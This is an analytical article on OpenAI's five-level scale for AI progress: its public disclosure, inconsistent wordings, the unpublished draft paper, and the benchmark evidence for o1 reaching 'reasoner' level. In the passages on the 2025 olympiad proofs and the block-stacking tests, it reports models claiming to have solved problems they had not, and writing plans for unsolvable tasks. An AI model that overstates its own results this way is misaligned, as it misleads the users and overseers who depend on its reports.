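# OpenAI's five levels of AI, from chatbots to organizations

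## What the five levels are and how they became public

OpenAI's five levels are stages that the company drew up in 2024 to track its progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). From Level 1 to Level 5, they are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. By "organizations," OpenAI means AI that can do the work of a whole organization. OpenAI showed the list to its staff first. The public learned of it from a Bloomberg article in July 2024, then from a short post by the company on X and from interviews with its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI also drafted a longer paper on the levels but did not publish it.

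### OpenAI, AGI and the case for stages

OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT. Altman co-founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab to build general-purpose AI that benefits everyone, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). In *How To Build The Future* (2024), an interview with Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, Altman recalled that people in the field at the time thought talk of AGI was crazy and "borderline irresponsible."

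OpenAI's charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." By this definition, the systems must work with considerable independence and do better than people, not just match them. The charter doesn't list occupations or provide a test, so it leaves open, for instance, whether manual labor counts.

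A definition like that can be used to judge whether a model is AGI, but not how much progress a company has made toward it. Staff and investors would only know that the company hadn't built AGI yet. OpenAI also needed a way to judge how close a project was to AGI in order to keep a promise in its charter. It had promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

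The question also mattered financially. As Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, OpenAI's license terms with Microsoft covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding when the company had reached AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale for measuring how smart their AI models* suggested that the scale could also become a common standard for comparing different developers' models. Similar scales already existed for self-driving cars, and researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed one for AI in 2023.

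### The disclosure in July 2024

OpenAI's leaders presented the levels at a staff meeting on July 9, 2024. Bloomberg reported on them two days later and reproduced an OpenAI document that named each level and described it in a few words. Other outlets retold the story over the following days, including Axios in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had shared the five levels with employees that week, Quartz reported. The spokesperson described a range from the chatbots of the day to AI that does an organization's work. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said that leaders had also shown employees a research project with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, and that it displayed human-like reasoning. OpenAI declined to comment further. The public therefore had only one anonymous description of the demonstration, without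 details of what the model had to do or how well it did it.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at Level 1 and "on the cusp" of Level 2. Accounts differ on who told Bloomberg this. Quartz credits the spokesperson with the statement that Level 2 was close, while The Decoder credits a source familiar with the matter. In either case, the assessment came from OpenAI's own management, and outsiders had no way to check it. Goldman noted that the position was a comfortable one, since a company close to Level 2 looks neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead. Axios observed that the latest product on sale was GPT-4o, a model that combined text and images in new ways, and that human-level reasoning was still in the future.

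Quartz reported that the executives who devised the list could still change it after hearing from employees, investors and the board, and that OpenAI intended to show it to investors and other outsiders.

On July 23 OpenAI itself wrote on X that it was developing levels to help "us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress," according to *5 Steps That OpenAI Thinks Will Lead to Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It described the levels as "a work in progress" and promised to share more soon. It made the statement alongside others about how it was prioritizing safety. OpenAI thus confirmed that a scale existed, but it did not list the levels, say how many there were, or mention AGI.

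### Altman's explanation and the three sets of wordings

Altman filled in some of the detail in November 2024, when Tan asked about Levels 3, 4 and 5. He said OpenAI had levels because AGI had become a "badly overloaded word" that people used to mean different things. OpenAI had contributed to this by using more than one definition. Its charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." A system could plausibly meet one definition and not the other.

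In a Y Combinator recording, Altman called the levels "our best guess roughly of the order of things." That guess covers only the order in which abilities will arrive, not when they will arrive, how large the gaps between them will be, or how anyone would recognize that one had arrived.

By then, three versions of the list were in circulation: the labels in the document, the fuller descriptions that other outlets took from Bloomberg's article, and Altman's spoken account.

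| Level | Label in the document, as listed by Axios | Fuller description, from retellings of Bloomberg's article | Altman to Tan, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | Quartz: the conversational AI available at the time | "These chatbots" |
| 2. Reasoners | "Human-level problem-solving" | Goldman: does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools | No description beyond the name; OpenAI thinks it got there with its model o1 |
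| 3. Agents | "Systems that can take actions" | Quartz: performs different actions for a user over "several days" | Longer tasks, with many interactions with an environment, requests for human help when needed, and working together |
| 4. Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Quartz: helps develop new inventions. The Decoder: makes new inventions | Like a scientist: explores something poorly understood over a long period and figures it out |
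| 5. Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | Quartz: does the same amount of work as an organization | The same again, at the scale of a whole company or organization |

None of the three versions includes a test, a score or a named judge. Readers can therefore use only the wording to decide whether a system has reached a level, and from Level 2 upward the standard it sets differs between versions.

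The label for Level 2, "human-level" problem-solving, doesn't specify which human. In the fuller description, the standard is a person with a doctorate solving basic problems without tools, which presumably means no reference books, calculator or computer. These limits make the standard less demanding than the doctorate suggests. Few people with doctorates work that way, so a model could meet the standard and still fall well short of what the same person does in an ordinary week at a laboratory.

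The gap is wider at Level 3. An agent, in the usual sense, is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as using a browser or running code, and responding to the results. "Systems that can take actions" is broader, and read literally it would include a chatbot that can run a web search. Acting on someone's behalf for several days is harder, because small errors pile up, circumstances change, and the system has to notice when it has gone wrong. *5 Steps That OpenAI Thinks Will Lead to Artificial Intelligence* quotes Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, who took this level to mean a stand-in that "could replace you for a few days when you go on vacation."

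Altman's account to Tan falls between the other two. He described longer tasks but didn't specify their length. He also allowed the agent to ask people for help, which makes the level easier to reach because the agent doesn't have to overcome every difficulty alone. None of the three versions includes reliability, though it may matter most to a user. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, had identified reliability as the main obstacle. The Decoder reported his view that agents which act reliably would have to wait for GPT-6, two generations away.

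Level 4 has the same problem, but worse, because "make new inventions" describes an inventor, while "aid in invention" describes any helper, even a spreadsheet. In July 2024, the month OpenAI placed itself at Level 1, Toubia thought that innovators were in some ways already here, since people were using ChatGPT to come up with product ideas and write the code for them. If the label is taken literally, parts of Level 4 arrived before Levels 2 and 3, and the list is not in order.

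Altman's version avoids this. A system that investigates a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period needs the persistence of Level 3 and presumably the reasoning of Level 2, and Altman described Level 5 as doing "that" at the scale of a company. The order then makes sense because each level builds on the one below, but Level 4 becomes much harder to reach than the document's label suggests.

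Altman relaxed this high bar later in the conversation. Tan brought up a hackathon that Y Combinator had held with o1, a model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Camfer, a startup that makes computer-aided design software, had used o1 there to improve an airfoil over repeated attempts, from a shape that would not fly to one with competitive lift. Tan said that this sounded like Level 4. Altman replied that the step from Level 2 to Level 3 had always looked quick, but that the step from 3 to 4 had seemed much harder and likely to need "medium-sized or larger new ideas." The airfoil and a few other demonstrations had persuaded him that existing models, used creatively, could already produce a great deal of innovation. He did not object that a team of engineers had set up the airfoil problem and supplied the design software, or that airfoils are among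 the better understood objects in engineering.

That may well be true, but it concerns the version of Level 4 in which a model helps people innovate. A few minutes later in the same interview, Altman described the version in which the model acts as the scientist.

Level 5 is the vaguest level, and Altman himself called it "slightly amorphous." Organizations range from a two-person shop to a national health service, and no version of the wording specifies a size or kind. Tan suggested that several agents that correct one another and work together already look like an organization "at a very micro level." By that standard, Level 5 could come early and easily, but it could come very late if the organization in mind is a large manufacturer with suppliers, regulators and a factory floor.

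### Where AGI falls on the scale

The scale is meant to track progress toward AGI, but AGI is not one of its levels. The day after Bloomberg's report, Goldman asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 4 or Level 5, or whether there would be a Level 6. The Decoder took the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter to correspond to Level 5.

Level 5 does not neatly match the charter's definition of AGI. Under the charter, AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Level 5 requires AI to do the work of a single organization. An AI that ran an entire insurance company would reach Level 5 as worded but might be useless at nursing, plumbing or running a restaurant. The charter also requires high autonomy, and Axios noted that the levels don't mention AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. Even Level 3 agents act on behalf of a user.

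Altman set the question aside. In an interview that Bloomberg published in January 2025, he complained that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and said one could find people who would call each of the five levels AGI, as PYMNTS reported in *Sam Altman*. The levels were meant to give "some more specific grounding" on where the company stood, instead of an argument over whether a given system was AGI. That question still mattered, though, for the contract with Microsoft.

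## The unpublished paper on the five levels

OpenAI promised in July 2024 to share more about its levels soon. Some of its staff wrote a longer paper, but the public heard of it only in June 2025, when Wired reported on a draft titled "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities." Wired had seen a version from September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview.

The draft probably came from a team led by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior advisor for AGI readiness, who left the company that October. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that his team had lately been "fleshing out" the company's "levels of AI" framework, and that he hoped he and OpenAI could publish a related paper soon. Futurism's *The world is also not ready* identified this framework as the five-level scale that Bloomberg had reported. Brundage didn't give the paper's title, so the link to the draft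 is an inference, but the subject and timing fit. His opinion of the term AGI fits too. He called it overloaded and more binary than makes sense, and according to Wired, the draft avoids a single definition of AGI for much the same reason.

### What the draft contains

In the draft, Level 1 is AI that uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks for users as well as a beginner, and sometimes better. Level 2 is AI that does more advanced tasks on request, including some that might take a trained expert an hour. Wired reported that the draft cites other research to place many of OpenAI's models at Level 1 and describes some as starting to approach Level 2.

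Wired didn't identify that research, but one candidate is *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Google DeepMind researchers had published ten months earlier. The paper sorts AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Its Level 1, "emerging," means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, and includes ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2. The draft's "beginner" level is very close to this. From Level 2 upward, the paper compares systems only with adults who have the skill in question. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

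The two scales differ above Level 1. A percentile measures how well a system does a task, whatever the task's length, so a model could be at the 90th percentile for writing short emails and do very badly on a long report. The draft's Level 2 specifies a task length, an hour of an expert's time, but only requires that the system complete the task.

Morris and colleagues kept the term AGI and matched existing definitions to their levels. They thought the definition in OpenAI's charter best fit "virtuoso" AGI, and many of the other definitions best fit "competent" AGI. The draft instead replaces the term with a spectrum of increasing capability. That is defensible as a description of how AI improves, since nobody expects a system to become general on a single day. But like the public list, the draft leaves open which level counts as AGI.

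The draft also predicts how AI progress could affect education, jobs, science and politics, and it warns of new risks as systems become more powerful and autonomous. The public list includes no such predictions or warnings, although Bloomberg's original article, which TechCentral republished, presented it as part of OpenAI's effort to explain its thinking about safety. A scale based on the length of tasks is better suited to such predictions. If a model can do what takes a trained expert an hour, it can write a take-home essay or a junior analyst's memo, which is easier for a school or an employer to plan for than the arrival of "reasoners."

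### The same numbers on two scales

A system moves up the public list by doing a new kind of activity. In the two definitions that Wired quoted, it moves up by doing harder and longer tasks, and the person it is compared with changes from a beginner to a trained expert.

A system can therefore have different levels on the two scales. An assistant that books restaurant tables through a web browser takes actions, so it is at Level 3 on a literal reading of the public list. But it is at Level 1 in the draft, because a beginner can book a table in a few minutes. A chatbot that writes a sound legal memo in one reply takes no actions, but it meets the draft's description of Level 2 if the memo would have taken a lawyer an hour.

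The models OpenAI had in September 2024 illustrate the difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to the draft's Level 2. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI Doubling Rate*, which tabulates METR's figures, lists 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o and 22 minutes for o1-preview.

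Both figures are well short of an hour. GPT-4o's is less than a sixth of that, which puts it at Level 1 in the draft. The level of o1-preview is less clear, because the draft's definition doesn't include a success rate. A model with a horizon of 22 minutes will complete some hour-long tasks, but fewer than half of them. Whether o1-preview was already at Level 2 depends on whether occasional success is enough or the model has to succeed most of the time, so "approaching Level 2" is a fair description.

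GPT-4o is also at Level 1 on the public list, since it was the latest model on sale when OpenAI's leaders placed the company there. But Altman put o1 at Level 2. This doesn't contradict the draft's placement of o1. The public list's Level 2 is about basic problems that a person with a doctorate can solve without tools. Many of these are hard but short, and a physicist might need five minutes for one. The draft's hour of expert work usually involves looking things up, running something, finding that it fails and trying again. A model can be excellent at the five-minute problem and still fail at the longer job.

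These placements are rough. The time horizons come from software work, while the draft covers whatever users ask for, and a model's horizon could be much shorter or longer in law or accounting. The estimates also differ between analyses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique that reanalyzes METR's data on 228 tasks, gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes, against 5.4 in *AI Doubling Rate*. It also treats the full curve of success rates across task lengths as a more complete summary than the 50% point alone. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a revised set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the earlier confidence intervals. A correction as large as the one for GPT-4 would still leave o1-preview well short of an hour.

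Newer models soon passed the mark. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. That is five times the figure for o1-preview, released seven months earlier. The long-run trend they found would have produced one doubling in that time. By the time Wired described the draft, OpenAI was already selling a model that met its Level 2 on software tasks, even on the stricter reading.

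### Why OpenAI did not publish it

Wired's sources disagreed about why the paper was not published. Several said people inside OpenAI had cited the company's relationship with Microsoft as a reason to hold it back. The two companies were in talks over a contract that would limit Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared AGI, and a paper with specific claims about AI capabilities could have made that declaration harder. Another source said the paper had not met OpenAI's technical standards. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had held back the paper to protect its position with Microsoft, and described the five levels as an early attempt at classification and "not a scientific research paper."

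The Microsoft explanation gives OpenAI an understandable motive. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) showed that the 2019 contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, borrows the charter's definition of AGI almost word for word. If OpenAI had wanted to tell Microsoft that it had built a system that met this definition, it would have been awkward to have recently published a paper that called AGI too vague to define and compared most of OpenAI's models to beginners.

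But much of the awkward material was already public. Brundage had criticized the term in October 2024 while still on OpenAI's staff, and Altman did the same in his interview with Tan a month later. Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted either of them. The paper would have added an official placement of OpenAI's models, with thresholds that Microsoft could hold the company to. That would have been a real disadvantage for OpenAI, though a smaller one than the sources' account suggests.

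The two definitions that Wired quoted lend some support to the source who cited technical standards. Neither includes a set of tasks or a required success rate, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model has reached Level 2, as o1-preview shows. Morris and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their own scale, writing that unambiguous classification would need a standardized benchmark, and Google DeepMind let them publish without one. A reviewer at OpenAI could reasonably have been stricter, but the gap alone didn't make such a paper unpublishable.

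The spokesperson's description is a weaker explanation. OpenAI publishes many documents that aren't scientific papers, such as its charter, and it had publicly promised to say more about the levels. It is also odd to hold a paper to technical standards if nobody meant it as research. Both statements could be true if the authors had wanted a research paper and their managers decided it wasn't one, but neither Wired's source nor the spokesperson described it that way.

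Brundage's post suggests a more mundane possibility, that the paper lost its team. When he left, OpenAI moved the AGI Readiness group's economists under its new chief economist and spread the remaining staff across other teams. Brundage was arranging for some projects to go to a new team called Mission Alignment, but he didn't specify which ones. Work on a half-finished paper can easily lapse in a reorganization like that without anyone deciding to stop it. This wouldn't explain why Wired's sources remembered people mentioning Microsoft, though a paper is also easier to shelve when somebody raises a concern if nobody is responsible for it.

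The post shows that in late October 2024 Brundage still hoped to publish the paper, so if OpenAI had decided against it by then, he either didn't know or didn't regard the decision as final. He gave the company's limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that he could not publish on every topic he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's rules. He didn't connect his complaint to the levels paper or to Microsoft. Fortune (2024) recalled an earlier dispute in which Altman had criticized Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly faulted the company. That dispute suggests that OpenAI's leaders could be sensitive about publications even when no contract was at stake.

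If the talks with Microsoft were the only obstacle, OpenAI could have published the paper once they ended. The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), and the AGI clause itself appeared to end on April 27, 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI still did not publish the paper. This is only slight evidence against the Microsoft explanation, because by then the draft was badly out of date. Few companies would return to a 2024 framework whose second level their models had passed a year earlier.

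Court records haven't settled the matter either. The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), describes dozens of documents released between April 29 and May 1, 2026, but not the Five Levels paper. Its absence is unsurprising, since Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, and most of the exhibits are emails and financial records from 2015 to 2018.

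The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal messages from the last months of 2024, with dates and names. If Microsoft was the reason the paper wasn't published, the messages should show lawyers or executives discussing the contract, and the authors should have received no list of technical problems to fix. If the paper fell short on technical grounds, there should be reviewers' comments and probably a request for a revised version. If the reorganization stopped the paper, there may never have been a decision. A coauthor could settle much of this by describing what reviewers asked for, and when. Brundage is the obvious person to ask, but he wrote his post before the outcome was clear.

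## Level 2: o1 and the claim to human-level reasoning

OpenAI's claim to have reached Level 2 rests on o1, its first reasoning model. The company released a preview, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, two months after its leaders told staff that they were "on the cusp" of that level. On September 18, at a T-Mobile event, Altman said that o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*. He went further on October 1 at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. "I think we clearly got to level two," he said, in a recording included in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024).

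Altman changed his wording in the 13 days between the two statements, although no new public evidence had appeared. OpenAI released no new model in that time. On both dates, the only o1 models customers could use were o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper version called o1-mini. The full o1 didn't come out until December. The announcements at DevDay were all features for developers, such as a way to build voice assistants. OpenAI had published the full model's test results on September 12, so Altman could have cited them at either event.

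The statements are technically compatible, since a company at the beginning of a level has reached it. But at the T-Mobile event Altman also compared o1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. McKay (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, quotes him calling o1 the "GPT-2 stage" of a new kind of AI. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs but was poor at conversation. The comparison therefore suggests that o1 was an early and unreliable reasoner, which is hard to reconcile with "clearly." Axios had warned in July that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI.

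### How o1 works

A chatbot like GPT-4o runs on a language model that learned mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. As *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, such a model estimates the probability of a whole text from these predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To answer a question, the model picks a likely first token, then a likely second one, and so on. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) points out that the time this takes depends on the length of the reply, not the difficulty of the question. On a hard physics problem, the model may commit to the wrong formula in its first sentence.

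OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In outline, the model receives a problem and writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A program then scores the attempt. In methods of this kind, the reward usually depends on a clearly marked final answer, according to *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). If the attempt scores well, training makes similar steps more likely.

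OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, reported that the model learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. OpenAI didn't publish which problems it used or how it scored them. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 resembles AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, except that o1 learns to choose pieces of reasoning instead of Go moves.

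The formula above shows why intermediate steps help. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text on which its later predictions depend, so it can work out a quantity early and use it later, much as a person does on scratch paper. OpenAI hid these steps from users, partly for competitive reasons, and showed a summary written by the model instead. Developers still paid for the hidden tokens.

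OpenAI plotted o1's score on a mathematics exam against the computing used in training and against the computing used to answer, and the score rose steadily with both. But the computing axis was logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much computing as the last. Raising the score through repeated attempts also took many times more computing. On the same exam, o1 scored 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000.

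o1's training probably contributed a good deal to the improvement, beyond the effect of extra computing time. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) compared o1 with other ways of spending extra computing on an answer, such as generating many replies and keeping the best, or having a model revise its own work. o1 did better on most tasks in mathematics, coding and common sense.

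### The published results

OpenAI tested its models on science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming. The science and mathematics figures below are for one attempt at each question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces (programming, percentile among human competitors) | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

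GPQA comes closest to the reported criterion for Level 2, which was basic problem-solving on par with a person who has a doctorate but no tools. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Other experts, who had or were working toward a doctorate in the relevant field, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on average and had full access to the web.

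The Diamond set consists of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The checkers can't serve as a baseline, because choosing the questions this way guarantees them a score of 100%. OpenAI therefore recruited its own experts with PhDs and reported that o1 was the first model to beat such a group. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page that tracks benchmark scores, lists PhD-level experts at 69.7%, presumably OpenAI's figure.

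OpenAI didn't say in its post how many experts took part, how long they had or what they could look up. Those details matter because the margins were small. o1 beat the experts' 69.7% by about 15 questions and o1-preview beat it by about seven, so a slightly stronger or more patient panel could well have beaten o1-preview, the model customers were using. Much of o1's lead also came from physics, where it scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without the experts' scores by subject, it's impossible to know whether o1 was weak in chemistry or the chemistry questions were harder.

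The mathematics result has less to do with doctorates, because AIME is a 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. OpenAI wrote that o1 placed among the top 500 students nationally, but this refers to its score of 93%, for which the model made 1,000 attempts at each problem, which students cannot do.

In a product announcement published the same day as the research post, OpenAI (2024) made a more modest comparison: "the next model update," meaning the full o1, performed similarly to PhD students on hard science benchmarks. So when Altman said OpenAI had clearly reached Level 2, the best evidence was about a model the public couldn't yet try.

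OpenAI cautioned that beating the experts on this test didn't make o1 better than someone with a PhD in every respect, only stronger on some of the problems that such a person should be able to solve. The company expected GPT-4o to remain more capable for many common uses in the near term. In OpenAI's own comparison, human judges preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in data analysis, coding and math, but not on some language tasks. Altman called the model "still flawed, still limited" when he unveiled it.

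### What the tests leave out

GPQA and AIME questions are short and solvable, and they are graded only on the final answer. Researchers soon tested o1-preview on problems without those features.

Valmeekam and colleagues published the most damaging results within about a week of o1-preview's release. They used a planning test that requires the model to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. With three to five blocks, o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 problems, far above the previous best of 62.6%. When the researchers reworded the same problems so that nothing in them suggested blocks, the score fell to 52.8%. It fell to 37.3% when they used random strings in place of words. The model solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which kept the original wording but had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 moves.

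They also gave o1-preview 100 problems that had no solution. It recognized 27% of them as impossible, and for 54% it wrote a complete plan that couldn't work. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. A conventional planning program solved all the solvable problems in the three 600-problem sets, taking a fraction of a second on each.

These failures count heavily against the Level 2 claim because stacking blocks is among the most basic kinds of problem-solving. A person with a doctorate could solve the 20-block version without a computer, though slowly, by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. But earlier models had scored below 5% on the disguised problems, so o1-preview had clearly learned something they lacked. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had capped the preview's reasoning length,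 which may have lowered its scores.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found a subtler weakness in o1-preview, which did worse when the correct answer was an unlikely sequence of words. One task was to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same for every message, so a system that followed it should do equally well on any text. But o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% on likely messages to 47% on unlikely ones. Earlier models had shown the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues attributed it to next-word prediction, which they thought had probably remained a large part of o1's training. But they also found improvement on other tasks. o1-preview was right 99.9% of the time when it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first, which most models struggle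 to do.

In a better-known criticism, *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added a relevant-sounding but useless clause to grade-school math problems and saw accuracy drop by up to 65%. They concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally. They tested o1-preview, but the 65% drop was the worst result among 25 models, most of them small open ones, so it is weak evidence about o1 in particular.

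Petrov and colleagues tested whether leading models could write proofs, giving them the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, whose participants qualify through AIME and similar contests. Judges with olympiad experience graded the complete solutions. OpenAI's o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing time, averaged 1.2 points out of 42. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The result shows how far a test of final answers can overstate a model's grasp of mathematics, but it doesn't show that o1 fell short of Level 2, since most people with doctorates would also do badly on this exam.

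But at least one independent tester, a journalist, was impressed. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* ranked o1 "head and shoulders above" every other language model on the market and reported that it was surprisingly difficult to write puzzles o1 couldn't solve.

Perhaps the fairest test of the reported criterion came in February 2025. In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) assembled 57 problems that ranged from easy undergraduate exercises to steps in research papers. They made sure that none would require a person to use a calculator, which suits a comparison with someone who has no tools. Over five attempts, o1 solved an average of 97% of the standard undergraduate problems, 76% of the easy graduate problems, 34% of the harder graduate problems and 18% of the research problems. Chung and colleagues judged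 that a good graduate student could readily do most of the research problems.

Whether o1 reached Level 2 therefore depends on what "basic" means. If it means coursework up to the start of graduate school, o1 was roughly as good as a physicist with a doctorate and had a much broader range. If the standard is "human-level problem-solving," as in the document Bloomberg reproduced, o1 didn't meet it, because it failed puzzles that a patient adult can solve. Altman's September 18 statement fits this evidence better than his statement at DevDay.

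### Where the ability stands in 2026

OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its developer service and lists o1 as deprecated. In December 2024 it previewed a successor, o3. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, a well-known test of abstract puzzles, said o3 still could not do a "fair number" of simple tasks (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*).

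The tests that once separated models from experts are mostly no longer useful. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists three models at about 95% as of September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new releases because scores have leveled off near the top. Scores on proofs have also neared the top. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), while o1-pro scored less than 3% on the previous year's.

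In October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues set a much harder test in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity for problems that came out of current research, had no published solution, and had answers that were easy to check but hard to guess, and they collected 50. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighboring field would need considerably longer.

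Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer was no help. One problem, for example, is based on a calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, but the solver must find the result in four dimensions. This requires finding the original paper, adapting its equations, and writing a program to solve them numerically, since they have no exact solution. One of the paper's authors needed about a day.

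Chandra and colleagues gave the problems to five AI agents without hints. Each agent could write and run programs, and had eight hours per problem, or 20 hours for a set of linked problems. The agents attempted the whole collection twice, once with web search and once without. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, solved between 21 and 27. Running Astra with web search cost $116 for the whole collection, or about $2.33 per problem.

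The researchers first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found that the experts' solutions were wrong and Astra's answers were right. The one problem Astra failed with web search required finding the equation behind a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. Without web search, Astra missed three more, two of which it wrongly declared impossible. o1-preview tended to make the opposite mistake, inventing plans for problems that had no solution.

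Astra's result goes well beyond Level 2 as Bloomberg reported it. That level compares an AI with someone with a doctorate doing basic problems from memory, while Astra was compared with a leading specialist who has a computer, a library and a day to work. But Astra had programming tools in both rounds, so the test doesn't show how it would do without any. Chandra and colleagues also didn't have people take the test, so their human standard is an estimate of how long experts would need.

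For the same reasons, Astra's 98% isn't directly comparable to o1's 18% on TPBench's research problems. The problems differ, and o1 worked without tools. But tools probably explain only part of the gap, since Chung and colleagues found that having models check their algebra with Python barely improved the scores. TheoPhysEval's problems also look harder, because some of the answers would be publishable on their own, while TPBench's research problems are single steps within a paper.

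Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per round, so a difference of a few problems may be chance. GLM 5.3 did better without web search, largely because with search it made a sign error early in the linked set and carried it through the later problems. Some contributors had also used AI to help work out their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked. Correcting for these problems could not plausibly reduce a score of 49 out of 50 to a mediocre one.

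Still, as with GPQA and AIME, someone other than the agent chose the problems. In theoretical physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes late, after someone has built a theory, decided what to ask of it and turned that question into a calculation. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, which they didn't try to quantify, current agents are poor at these earlier stages. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is still interesting, but the agents seldom manage this. When asked to propose new problems, they tend to dwell on details that a person might find dull.

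## Level 3: Operator and the agents that followed

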